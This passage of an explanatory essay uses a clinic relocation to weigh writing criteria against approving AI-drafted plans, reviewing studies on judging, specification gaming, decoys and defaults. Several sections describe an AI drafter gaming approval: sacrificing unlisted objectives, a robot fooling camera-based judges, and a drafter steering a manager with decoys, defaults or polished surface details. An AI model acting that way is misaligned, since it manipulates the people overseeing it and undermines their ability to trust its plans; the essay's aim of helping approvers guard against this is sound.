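An AI-written list can still remind the manager of requirements she forgot, and she can strike out any the AI invented. But she shouldn't treat the list as complete. Keeney got a fuller list at Seagate by combining the answers of 12 executives, and the manager could likewise ask a nurse, a receptionist and a few patients.

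### Three rounds for the clinic

In the first round, the manager writes her goals before seeing any plan. She tries again with the warning about missing objectives in mind, and adds cold storage for the vaccines and a wheelchair-accessible front door. She marks her $80,000 budget as a limit, dates the list, and keeps a copy.

In the second round, she asks the drafter for plans that differ as much as possible, including one of a kind she did not ask for. There is some support for asking for variety. After studying how 15 practitioners refined criteria for judging AI outputs, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, recommend showing people varied cases so that their criteria don't become too specific. The drafter sends three plans:

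| | Central site | Edge of town | Rooms in a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving | $70,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Monthly rent | $9,000 | $6,500 | $8,000 |
| Days closed | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average journey | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Vaccine storage | Refrigerator moves last | Not mentioned | Hospital pharmacy |
| Wheelchair access | Ramp at the back | Ramp at the back | Ramp at the back |
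| Waiting room | Shared with dentist | Private | Shared with outpatients |

Because the vaccines are on her list, she notices that the edge-of-town plan does not mention them and asks the drafter to fix it. She then revises the list and writes down her reasons. She adds privacy and changes the three-day closure from a limit to a goal, because one more day closed could save her $2,500 a month in rent.

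She is also tempted to replace "a front door that wheelchair users can use" with "a ramp", because all three plans send wheelchair users round the back. She asks whether she would have changed the wording if one of the plans had offered a level front door. She would not, so she leaves it alone. Asking this is a useful test for any change that makes a standard easier to meet.

In the third round, she sends the revised list to a second drafter that has not seen the first three plans. This drafter should be a different AI model or, better, someone who has moved a clinic, because a second run of the same model may leave out the same things. Chen and colleagues had models generate extra candidates and check them, but the resulting lists were no better than the models' first attempts.

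Suppose the second drafter finds a former bank branch with a level front door and a small private waiting room. The manager had been leaning towards the hospital rooms, but she prefers the bank, which she would have missed if she had chosen from the first set. If the second drafter had found nothing better and its plans had brought no new objective to mind, she would have had a good reason to stop.

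The second drafter is not fully independent, because the first three plans influenced the list it received. She can check how much this matters by asking the drafter for one more plan based on her original, dated list. If that plan is very different from the others, she can identify which of her revisions caused the difference and decide whether she still agrees with them.

### How the rounds can fail

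Working in rounds takes time, and people often stop early. In Shankar's study, only three of the nine participants either went back to revise their criteria or stopped because they were satisfied or tired, though more than half said they would have liked to work more on their tests. Gregory and colleagues' proposed method could involve ten groups and repeated checks, which may be worthwhile for Lake Michigan but would be far too much for choosing a photocopier. The manager can probably justify three rounds because she will live with the result for years, but she has limited time before her lease runs out.

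The manager could also become fixed on her first set of criteria. The experts who used Attune checked its criteria once near the start and rarely returned to them, but kept adjusting the scores. They may have had good reason to be satisfied, and they had only about 40 minutes. But if the manager did the same, she could spend three rounds improving the hospital plan without asking whether her criteria were missing something. A second drafter helps only if she reads its plans before she has made up her mind.

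The hardest failure to detect is a gradual drift towards what the drafter offered. Each revision could seem sensible, yet the list could end up describing the first plan she saw. Her records would show what had changed, but not whether she had learned something or just got used to what she was offered. More rounds also give a drafter with an interest in the outcome more chances to influence her. If a removal firm drafted the plans for free, it could include a five-day closure in every plan until five days seemed normal.

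## Whether people judge plans better than they produce or specify them

Every round of drafting and revising relies on the manager to read the plans, notice what is wrong with them and decide which is best. People often defend approval by saying that judging is easier than doing, since most of us can tell a meal is good without being able to cook it.

That defence mixes up three comparisons. The first is judging against producing, where the manager might recognise a good plan that she couldn't have written. The second is judging against specifying, where she might get a better move by choosing among plans than by writing criteria for the drafter to meet. The third is judging value against judging facts, where she might be good at deciding whether she wants what a plan would bring about but bad at deciding whether it will work. Evidence on one comparison doesn't settle the others. For example,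 she could judge plans much better than she writes them and still end up with a worse plan than a drafter would have found by working from her criteria.

### Why checking is sometimes easier than finding

Suppose the clinic has 40 pieces of equipment, and the removal firm's two vans can only just carry the total weight. There are about 550 billion ways to divide 40 items between two vans, and few of them may keep both vans under their weight limit, so finding one could take a long time. But if someone hands the manager a loading list, she can check it within minutes by adding up the weights for each van.

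Computer scientists study many problems like this. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists think some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that finding a solution is sometimes harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this computational gap from two others. The factual gap, between recalling a name and picking it out of a list, depends on memory. The aesthetic gap, between recognising that Shakespeare wrote brilliantly and writing like him, has no objective measure. When the manager read about the shared waiting room and thought of privacy, that was closer to the factual gap. A feeling that a floor plan looks right would be closer to the aesthetic one. The mathematics of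 loading vans is not evidence for either of these gaps.

Checking the vans is easy because the list contains everything the check needs. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026), a good checker gives approvals that track the truth, takes far less work to run than producing a candidate, and stays reliable when someone is trying to get a false claim past it. Software that checks mathematical proofs meets these conditions. No comparable checker exists for a claim such as "this drug target is promising", whose truth depends on what happens in the world.

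Much of a plan for moving a clinic consists of predictions that can't be confirmed by reading it. The manager can read the weights of the equipment in the plan, but not whether the crew will finish by Sunday night or whether elderly patients will follow the clinic across town. The only complete check is to move the clinic. Until then the manager can only forecast, and forecasting well takes the same knowledge of moves and patients as planning well. So there is no general reason to expect an approver to forecast better than whoever wrote the plan.

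A careful drafter can turn some forecasts into claims the reader can check. The manager can't verify "the X-ray machine will fit in the lift" on its own, but she can if the plan gives the widths of the machine and the lift.

### Marking other people's reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), 195 American adults each solved three school-level maths problems and marked nine written solutions to other problems. They solved 80.8% of their problems correctly. When marking, they correctly judged 83.1% of the sound solutions, 80.3% of those with bad reasoning and a wrong answer, and 74.5% of those with bad reasoning and a correct answer.

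So people marked about as accurately as they solved, and slightly worse when a correct answer hid the flaw. The comparison also favours marking, because the researchers counted a mark as right if a sound solution got full marks or a flawed one got anything less. Someone who marked at random would therefore often be right, while someone who guessed at a solution hardly ever would be. Marking did take significantly less time than solving, which matters to a manager who could read several plans in the hours it would take to write one.

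She would have trouble spotting omissions. Some of the flawed solutions lacked a step that the argument needed, and people did little better than chance at judging those solutions. A reader can fill in a missing step without noticing, just as the students and mechanics shown a pruned fault tree barely noticed the missing branches.

Having an AI system do the checking would not fix this. The nine models that Sun and colleagues tested each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but all did poorly at spotting missing steps. On the full set of solutions with bad reasoning and correct answers, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, marked 83.4% correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-5 marked only 51.6% correctly. The models often solved the problem themselves and passed the solution because its answer matched theirs. One solution contained no calculation, only the claim that a boy must own 20 trucks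 because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had not written.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) provides better evidence for judging, because it had people judge their own arguments without knowing it. In the first experiment, 237 people answered five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. For one problem, the argument was actually their own, and the researchers told them that they had originally given a different answer.

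Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%. Those in the first experiment rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they weren't just being stubborn. The share with the right answer to that problem rose from 41% to 62%.

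This is good evidence that people hold an argument to a higher standard when they think someone else wrote it. But they also rejected two in five of their own good arguments, so it isn't evidence that they judge well in general. People who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the results come from the weaker reasoners.

Trouche and colleagues think people examine an argument closely when they dislike its conclusion and accept it easily when they like it, whoever wrote it. A manager leaning towards the hospital rooms will probably read the plan for the bank more critically than the hospital plan. Having an AI system write the plans removes her pride of authorship, but not her preference for a site. It would help to have her favourite plan reviewed by a colleague who prefers a different one.

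### Choosing among ideas

According to Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but earlier research had found no relation between the number of ideas and the quality of those that people select. So the usual case for brainstorming, that a group with more ideas will have more good ones and therefore choose a better one, seems to be only half true. *Productivity is not enough* (2006) compared how well people generate and select ideas when they brainstorm in groups and when they work separately. In many such studies, neither the groups nor the people working separately were better at selecting ideas, and neither reliably picked the best ones more often than chance would.

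One explanation is that people are selecting for feasibility. Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014), in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, report that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Researchers who want creative ideas will count that as poor selection, but people who have to carry out the idea may be right to choose this way, for example when a lease is about to run out and a more brilliant plan might fail.

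Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2009) review several of these experiments in *After the brainstorm* and conclude that good selection depends on using the right criteria. This is a reason to specify some criteria even when relying on approval. If the manager wants an unusual solution, she should write that down before she reads the plans, because otherwise she will probably pick the safest one.

### Approving plans that an AI system wrote

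The most direct evidence on approving AI plans comes from a study by He and colleagues, in which an AI agent planned six everyday tasks. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Three plans were perfect and three had flaws. Two of the four groups of participants could edit the plans, and the other two could only read them.

| Task | Agent's plan | Average after editing | Readers who judged the plan correctly |
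|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 11% to 20% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11% to 21% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3% to 10% |
| Setting an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 | 94% to 97% |
| Booking a flight | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 | 84% to 87% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 | 81% |

The last column shows how often people trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Overall, they were right about half the time, which is what someone would score by trusting all six plans. Most people seem to have trusted nearly all of them.

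Editing clearly helped only one plan, the currency plan, which put two transactions into a single step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped a transaction. When people could edit the plan, the task succeeded 10% to 13% of the time, instead of never. But editing damaged all three perfect plans. When the agent carried out the alarm plan without further help, it succeeded 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% after people had edited it.

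The researchers paid a small bonus for each high-quality plan, so participants had reason to be careful. But the flaws were hard to see, and someone who had just learned the one-action rule in a tutorial could easily miss a step that broke it. People who work with such an agent every day would probably catch more. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. With a better planner, trusting every plan is safer, but unnecessary edits make up a larger share of an approver's changes.

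Explanations might help an approver find flaws in a plan. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people decided whether to accept an AI's plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the plans were wrong. People judged 76% correctly with no help and 88% with an explanation. When they could instead ask the AI to revise a plan, they judged 69% correctly, a drop that could be due to chance. Their trust in the planner tended to rise when they could ask for revisions.

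The benefit of explanations is less impressive than it looks, because these explanations included whether the plan was right, for example that it was wrong because the robot never moved the fourth ball. Such an explanation is very useful when it comes from someone who knows the answer, but a drafter that hasn't noticed its own mistake can't provide one. The result for revisions points to a risk of working in rounds, since an approver who has asked for a change may read the new version less critically.

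### Research ideas before and after the work

If approvers can forecast whether a plan will work, their ratings of the written plan should predict how it turns out. Researchers have tested this on a reasonable scale for only a few kinds of plan, including research ideas. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with 43 ideas for studying language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Reviewers had already rated the written ideas from 1 to 10, without knowing where each came from. The researchers then recruited 43 people to carry out one idea each, which took about 100 hours on average, and new reviewers rated the finished work.

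| Average rating | AI ideas on paper | AI ideas carried out | Human ideas on paper | Human ideas carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the other group on every measure before the ideas were carried out, but lower on all of them afterwards. With 43 ideas, the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further.

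Ratings on paper also predicted very little within each group. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.3, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any such correlation. Even so, an approver would have had little reason to expect better results from the highest-rated AI idea than from one picked at random.

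The reviewers' comments help explain why. Reviewers who saw only the written proposals tended to assume that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. They rarely mentioned cost or weak comparisons, which became obvious once someone had carried out the idea. Reviewers liked one AI idea partly because it proposed having native speakers rate the results. The person who carried it out used automatic ratings to save time and money, and the later reviewers criticised the lack of human ones. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, though excluding those ideas did not change the findings. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

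The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, but newer systems have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people in the same fields went on to publish. When experts reviewed proposals and papers blind, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. These experts saw the problem despite the good presentation, but a manager who moves a clinic once in her career would have more trouble seeing it in a plan for the move.

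Experts also disagree about which plans are good. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers read each proposal, scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers in the other pair agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Discussion didn't raise agreement on less confident judgements.

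To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these judgments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the other models' agreement was close to chance.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and researchers with similar training could agree on the wrong answer. But low agreement limits how accurate the typical judge can be, because when two people disagree about which proposal is better, one of them is wrong. If the manager has a colleague who knows the clinic, the two should score the plans separately before they talk, and give little weight to any ranking that neither feels sure of. Talking can quickly clear up misreadings, which caused some of the researchers'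 disagreements.

### How much a longer search is worth

Few studies directly compare judging with specifying, and their results differ. Comparing clips worked better than writing a formula for the backflip, while people in the honour society contest gained no accuracy from writing their own rules. A machine can use a specification to search through options, a big advantage that neither study covers. The manager may have the patience to read four plans, while an AI drafter with a list of her objectives could score a thousand overnight.

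The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and so do a judge's scores. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between the two. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of *n* plans, the expected gain over a random plan, in standard deviations of true value, is

gain = ρ · E[max of *n*]

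where E[max of *n*] is the expected size of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve.

Reddy and Karmakar give a short proof. If *P* is a plan's score and *G* is its true value, both measured in standard deviations from the average, then *G* = ρ*P* + √(1 − ρ²)·*Z*, where *Z* is the part of the plan's value not captured by the score. *Z* averages zero and is unrelated to *P*, so picking the plan with the highest *P* leaves the average of *Z* at zero. The expected value of the chosen plan is therefore ρ times its expected score.

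The next step is to estimate a correlation for the machine. The students choosing internships had listed 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. Suppose all the objectives matter equally and vary independently from plan to plan, each with variance 1. The total over the listed objectives then has variance 6.8, and the total over all of them has variance 14.8. Their covariance is 6.8, because the two totals share only the listed objectives. The correlation is therefore 6.8 / √(6.8 × 14.8) = √(6.8/14.8) ≈ 0.68.

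| | Plans considered | ρ | E[max of *n*] | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approving | 4 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect judge approving | 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Machine searching with the specification | 1,000 | 0.68 | 3.24 | 2.20 |
| Person approving | 200 | 0.80 | 2.75 | 2.20 |

The person judges plans better than the machine here, but the machine finds a much better plan. Even a perfect judge choosing among four plans would gain less than half as much as the machine. To match it, the person would have to read about 200 plans without getting tired.

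Assuming a correlation of 0.8 is also optimistic. The research ideas suggest a figure near zero for forecasting results from a written proposal, and with ρ at zero the formula gives no gain however many plans there are. This could also explain why people with more ideas didn't select better ones. The safety proposals allow a rough estimate of ρ. If two experts' scores correlate at *r*, they should agree on which of two proposals is better with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. Agreement of 53% means *r* is about 0.09, and if the experts make independent errors, ρ is the square root of that, about 0.31. The 68% agreement for confident judgements after discussion gives a ρ of about 0.73. If the experts share blind spots, ρ is lower than these estimates, because some of their agreement comes from making the same mistakes.

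The manager can also combine the two methods. Suppose the machine searches 1,000 plans with her list and sends her the best four, and she chooses among them by the objectives she forgot to list. If her judgement of those objectives correlates at 0.8 with their true value, the total gain rises to about 2.6. In this model, her judgement is most useful at the end of a search, on matters that her specification didn't cover.

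### When the search sacrifices what the list left out

The machine's large gain depends on the assumption that objectives vary independently. Under that assumption, the plan that scores best on the listed objectives is average on the others. In practice, objectives often compete for the same money and space, so a plan may score well on the listed objectives because it does badly on the others.

In the normal model, the machine searching 1,000 plans can still do better than the person judging four despite this conflict. They come out about equal when the correlation between the listed and unlisted totals is −0.75. At −0.92 the machine does no better than picking a plan at random, and beyond that it does worse. But the model assumes a fixed collection of plans, like flats on a website. An AI drafter can also rewrite a plan, and it can raise the score by cutting something its instructions don't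 mention.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A constraint, such as a budget, prevents her from having unlimited amounts of everything. A robot receives a goal that mentions only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and keeps changing the world to do better on that goal.

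Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose the robot has settled but some unlisted attribute is above its minimum. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use what it saves to raise a listed one. That would improve its score, so it can't have settled.

If the manager's list covers only rent, closure and travel, the drafter will treat a private waiting room as just a cost. It will make the room shared, then thin the walls, then remove the chairs, as long as each change saves a little rent and the rules permit it.

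The first theorem doesn't prove that she ends up worse off, because large gains on rent could make up for losing the chairs. The second theorem's condition for real harm is that, for every level of overall value, the set of achievable states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that no attribute can become extreme while overall value stays at or above that level. If the condition holds and the unlisted attributes can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete goal eventually pushes overall value below any given level. If the condition fails, this harm is no longer guaranteed for some incomplete goals.

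Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They want the highest total of the four, but the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100. The robot's goal includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the robot shifts resources towards its goal, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. When diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the total is about 14.1, less than at the start.

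The early improvement makes the problem hard to spot, because a designer who checked halfway would see an incomplete goal working well and let the robot continue. The danger grows with the power of the search, so a drafter that makes modest improvements to the manager's current arrangements may never reach the harmful stage. Building codes and health rules also stop some attributes from falling very far.

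Approval can fail in the same way. A drafter who learns which plans the manager accepts may neglect anything she can't see on the page, just as if she had left it off a list of objectives. For example, the robot that put its hand in front of the camera had learned to win its judges' approval without grasping the object.

Reddy and Karmakar measured a similar failure in a small test. A computer generated short programs from six simple operations, such as adding one or doubling, and a judge picked the one that looked most likely to be correct. A judge that ran every program made better picks as the number of candidates grew, averaging 0.83 out of 1 with 2,048 candidates. A judge that had learned only surface features did best with about 512 candidates, and with 2,048 its picks averaged 0.10, hardly better than the 0.08 for a program chosen at random.

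The normal model can't produce a decline like this, because in that model a poor judge still gains, only more slowly. In a larger version of the test, the poor judge's results levelled off instead of declining. Real AI judges of computer code also did much better than their low correlations predicted, because they were good at recognising the best candidates. The gains in the table could therefore be too high or too low for a real planner, but a better judge generally gains more from a longer search.

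Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the goal refer to everything in the world, including what the person didn't think to mention, so that the robot avoids side effects. The manager can approximate this by telling the drafter to keep everything as it is at her current clinic unless her list requires a change, and to report every exception. That would protect the chairs and the vaccine refrigerator even if she thought of neither. It would also rule out some improvements, so it suits a manager who is fairly happy with her current clinic.

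The other remedy is to update the goal at regular intervals as resources shift. They prove that, in their model, this can make the person better off even if the robot behaves as badly as its goal allows. This is a mathematical reason to work in rounds, but the person has to notice what is running low, and more rounds won't help if, for example, none of the drafts show that the walls are thin.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental support. The researchers trained a small language model to write short fiction, with the model's original version as the judge. This can work because the model was better at picking the best of its own stories than at writing one that good on a single try. When the judge scored stories against fixed written criteria, the scores kept climbing but the stories soon stopped improving. In another version, the judge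 compared stories in pairs, and the researchers added a new criterion every 100 training steps. The resulting model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the model trained on fixed criteria. Human readers also preferred its stories to the original's.

That version changed both the criteria and the way of judging, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. The researchers had also prepared all the criteria before training. Changing the goal made the list harder to exploit but didn't reveal any objectives missing from it.

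## How far the options on offer shape what people want

The comparison of a person reading four plans with a machine searching a thousand assumed that her score for a plan doesn't depend on the other plans she reads with it. If that is wrong, a drafter can get her to approve a particular plan by changing only the alternatives. Since the early 1980s, marketing researchers have tested whether alternatives affect choices in this way, and since 2014 they have argued about how often the effect occurs outside questionnaires.

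Suppose the manager ran a much larger clinic, with a budget to match, and had two plans for moving it. Plan A costs $200,000 and closes the clinic for 10 days. Plan B costs $300,000 and closes it for 4 days. Choosing B means paying $100,000 to stay open for 6 more days, or about $16,700 a day. She has never had to decide what an extra day open is worth, so she could choose either plan.

### Adding a worse plan

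The drafter now adds plan C, which costs $320,000 and closes the clinic for 5 days. C is worse than B on both counts, so nobody who has seen B should want it. But C is better than A on one count, because it closes the clinic for half as long. Researchers call a plan like C a decoy. People tend to choose B more often once C is available, which researchers call the attraction effect.

Under most theories of choice, adding an option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing one but can't increase it. Huber, Payne and Puto tested this rule in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) with 153 business students, who chose among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and televisions. Two numbers described each option, such as the price of a six-pack and its quality score out of 100. Adding a decoy that resembled one option but was worse than it raised that option's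 share by about 9 percentage points on average, although only 2% chose the decoy. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect on shares was only 3 points, perhaps because they remembered their first answers.

A decoy that was worse than its neighbour on both counts, as C is, gained the neighbour 8 points. The most effective decoys, which gained the neighbour 13 points, were as good on its stronger count and worse only on its weaker one. For B, such a decoy would be a plan that closed the clinic for 4 days and cost $320,000. Huber and colleagues suggest that people spot the inferior option more easily when the two options differ on only one count.

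### Adding a more extreme plan

Suppose the drafter adds plan D instead of C. D costs $420,000 and closes the clinic for one day, and a manager who hated closures might reasonably pick it. But adding D also makes B the middle option, and people tend to favour the middle option, a tendency called the compromise effect. B may lose a few supporters to D, but it should become more popular relative to A.

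Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that people would choose an option more often when it was in the middle of a set, and then found this effect among 372 marketing students. A calculator with 16 functions got 26% of choices when it was the simplest of three, and 48% when an even simpler model replaced the most complicated one. Across 11 such comparisons, an option's share was 17.5 percentage points higher on average when it was in the middle. Simonson later had doubts about constructed preferences despite having found such effects himself.

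For two of the products, one option was shown but could not be bought, and it still made the option closest to it more popular. The share of people choosing one calculator battery rose from 34% to 60% this way. A drafter could therefore push the manager towards B just by mentioning that it had looked into a one-day move but the removal firm was fully booked.

### Why the extra plan matters

Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offer two explanations. One is that people dislike extremes, and the other is that they judge a trade-off by comparing it with others in the set. Going from B to D costs $120,000 for three days, or $40,000 a day, which makes the $16,700 a day for going from A to B look cheap. C has a similar effect, since going from A to C costs $24,000 a day. B can therefore look like a bargain to the manager even though she still doesn't know what a day is worth to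 her clinic.

Simonson's earlier explanation was that people who are unsure what they want choose whatever they can best justify. "B is cheaper and quicker than C" is easier to defend as a reason than "six days are worth $100,000" because it is a fact rather than an opinion. To test this explanation, he told some students that their choices would appear in a booklet under their names and that they might have to defend those choices to the class. The attraction effect was an average of 17 points larger in this group across the four brands. The compromise effect was also larger in a pilot study, but not in the main study.

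So having to answer to a board may not protect the manager from a decoy, and could make her more susceptible to it. She would do better to prepare a justification for B against A without referring to C, because her real choice is between A and B.

### Seeing one plan alone

Often there is no other plan. The drafter sends one, and the manager says yes or no. Christopher Hsee's 1996 paper on what he called the evaluability hypothesis shows how much this can change a judgement. He asked people to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay:

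| | Entries | Condition | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| Second dictionary | 20,000 | Torn cover | $20 | $27 |

People who saw both music dictionaries paid more for the one with twice as many entries, but people who saw only one paid more if it was the one in good condition. This reversal differs from the one in the gambling experiments because everyone answered the same question, about price, and only some could compare the dictionaries. Without a comparison, people can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

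A plan for a clinic is full of numbers that, like the 10,000 entries, are hard to judge alone. Six air changes an hour will mean nothing to the manager unless she sees another building with twelve, but a stained carpet bothers her straight away. If she sees each building alone, she may turn down a well-ventilated one because of its carpet. A drafter seeking quick approval can exploit this by polishing the things she can judge at a glance. She can easily guard against this by asking what is usual, such as how long clinics of her size normally close, which gives her a comparison even without a second plan.

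People also judge a plan less critically when they see it alone. For *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006), Maryam Tohidi and colleagues had people try out paper mock-ups of a control panel for household heating. Some people saw one design, and others saw three that did the same job in different styles. Those who saw a single design rated it higher and were more reluctant to criticise it than people who saw the same design among three. Perhaps people don't like to criticise a designer's only design, or perhaps they can't easily see a fault until they see a design without it. Seeing three designs did not make people any better at suggesting improvements, so extra plans would help the manager find problems but not solve them.

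Readers in the study of everyday AI plans saw one plan for each task, which may be part of why they trusted nearly all the plans. The study had no group that saw several plans for the same task, so it can't confirm this.

Seeing plans together doesn't always give the truer judgement. Hsee and Jiao Zhang pointed out in 2004 that people compare options side by side and then live with only one of them. Patients may never notice a difference that looks large in a table, such as 15 minutes' travel against 18. If the manager wants to know what will matter once the clinic has moved, she could read each plan alone and write down her reaction before comparing them.

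### The box that is already ticked

A drafter can also set a default, which is the plan that goes ahead if the manager does nothing. For example, it might send plans A, B and D with B already ticked and a note that work will start on Monday unless she picks another.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations, a large effect for such a small change. The effect varied widely between studies, and some found none. Defaults worked better when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had. Studies that find no effect are harder to publish, so the true average is probably somewhat lower.

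*Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care* (2013), by Scott Halpern and colleagues, suggests that defaults affect even choices people care about, not just minor ones such as which newsletter they receive. In this trial, 132 seriously ill patients each received one of three forms for recording their wishes. One form had comfort already ticked as the goal of care, another had extending life ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Of the patients whose form had comfort ticked, 77% chose comfort, compared with 43% when extending life was ticked and 61% when nothing was.

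Of the patients given the life-extending form, 43% crossed out the ticked option and chose comfort. But a gap of 34 points on a question like this makes it seem unlikely that most of them arrived with a settled answer. George Loewenstein, one of Halpern's co-authors, later ran a similar exercise in which healthy people filled in imaginary directives and were told about the default. The default still influenced what they chose.

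Halpern's forms asked patients for their goals before any doctor had proposed a treatment, so the trial challenges the view that stating goals first keeps out the drafter's influence. When an AI system completes the specification and asks the manager to correct it, as some coding tools do, every line is a default. The manager could write her own list before opening the completed one.

### Do decoys work outside tables of numbers?

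The attraction effect has held up less well than the effect of defaults. In most of the experiments that found it, people chose between options described by two numbers each, whereas people shopping for a television usually look at the picture. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, report 38 studies of what happens when people can see, taste or touch some of what they are choosing.

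In one experiment, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some were also offered a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, which is plainly worse than the second bet. When the chances appeared as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the second bet, from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. People could read the wheels well, so they weren't missing the information.

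Across the series, the effect appeared in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five that added a picture or a description to the numbers. There was no significant attraction effect in any of another 27 tests, in which people could experience at least one feature directly or learn about it without numbers. Sometimes the decoy made the option it resembled less popular. When people also tasted a watered-down grape drink, 39% chose the ordinary grape drink instead of 53%, though that drop could be chance. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce several well-known demonstrations, including one from the opening chapter of a bestseller by Dan Ariely.

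In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results. That is more than chance would give, but far fewer than their studies should have detected if the effect were as dependable as textbooks said. The effect shrank a lot when words or pictures distinguished the options.

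In a reply the same year, Huber, Payne and Puto argued mainly that a decoy has little effect on someone who clearly prefers one of the original options, and more on someone whose preferences are weak, for instance because the options are unfamiliar. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), who quote this argument, see it as a limitation because the research has covered only people who were close to indifferent. Some of the critics' decoys were also odd, such as a mouldy orange, an earwax-flavoured jelly bean and a bottle of "Duck Fart Spring Water", and a decoy that disgusts people may well put them off whatever it resembles.

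Farmer and colleagues (2016) list experiments that also found the effect in gambles, judgements of shape and size, animals' food choices, and slime mould. So the effect exists, but the 2014 papers undermine the belief that a shop or a drafter can rely on it.

How the plans are presented to the manager matters a good deal. A summary table of costs and closing days is much like the questionnaires that produce the effect, while walking round the buildings is more like tasting the drinks. Most plans also have more than two attributes, and Huber and colleagues expected an inferior option to have less effect as options became more complicated, because people would find it harder to see that it was worse in every respect. A drafter that wanted to use a decoy on her would do best with a one-page summary that showed only cost and closing days.

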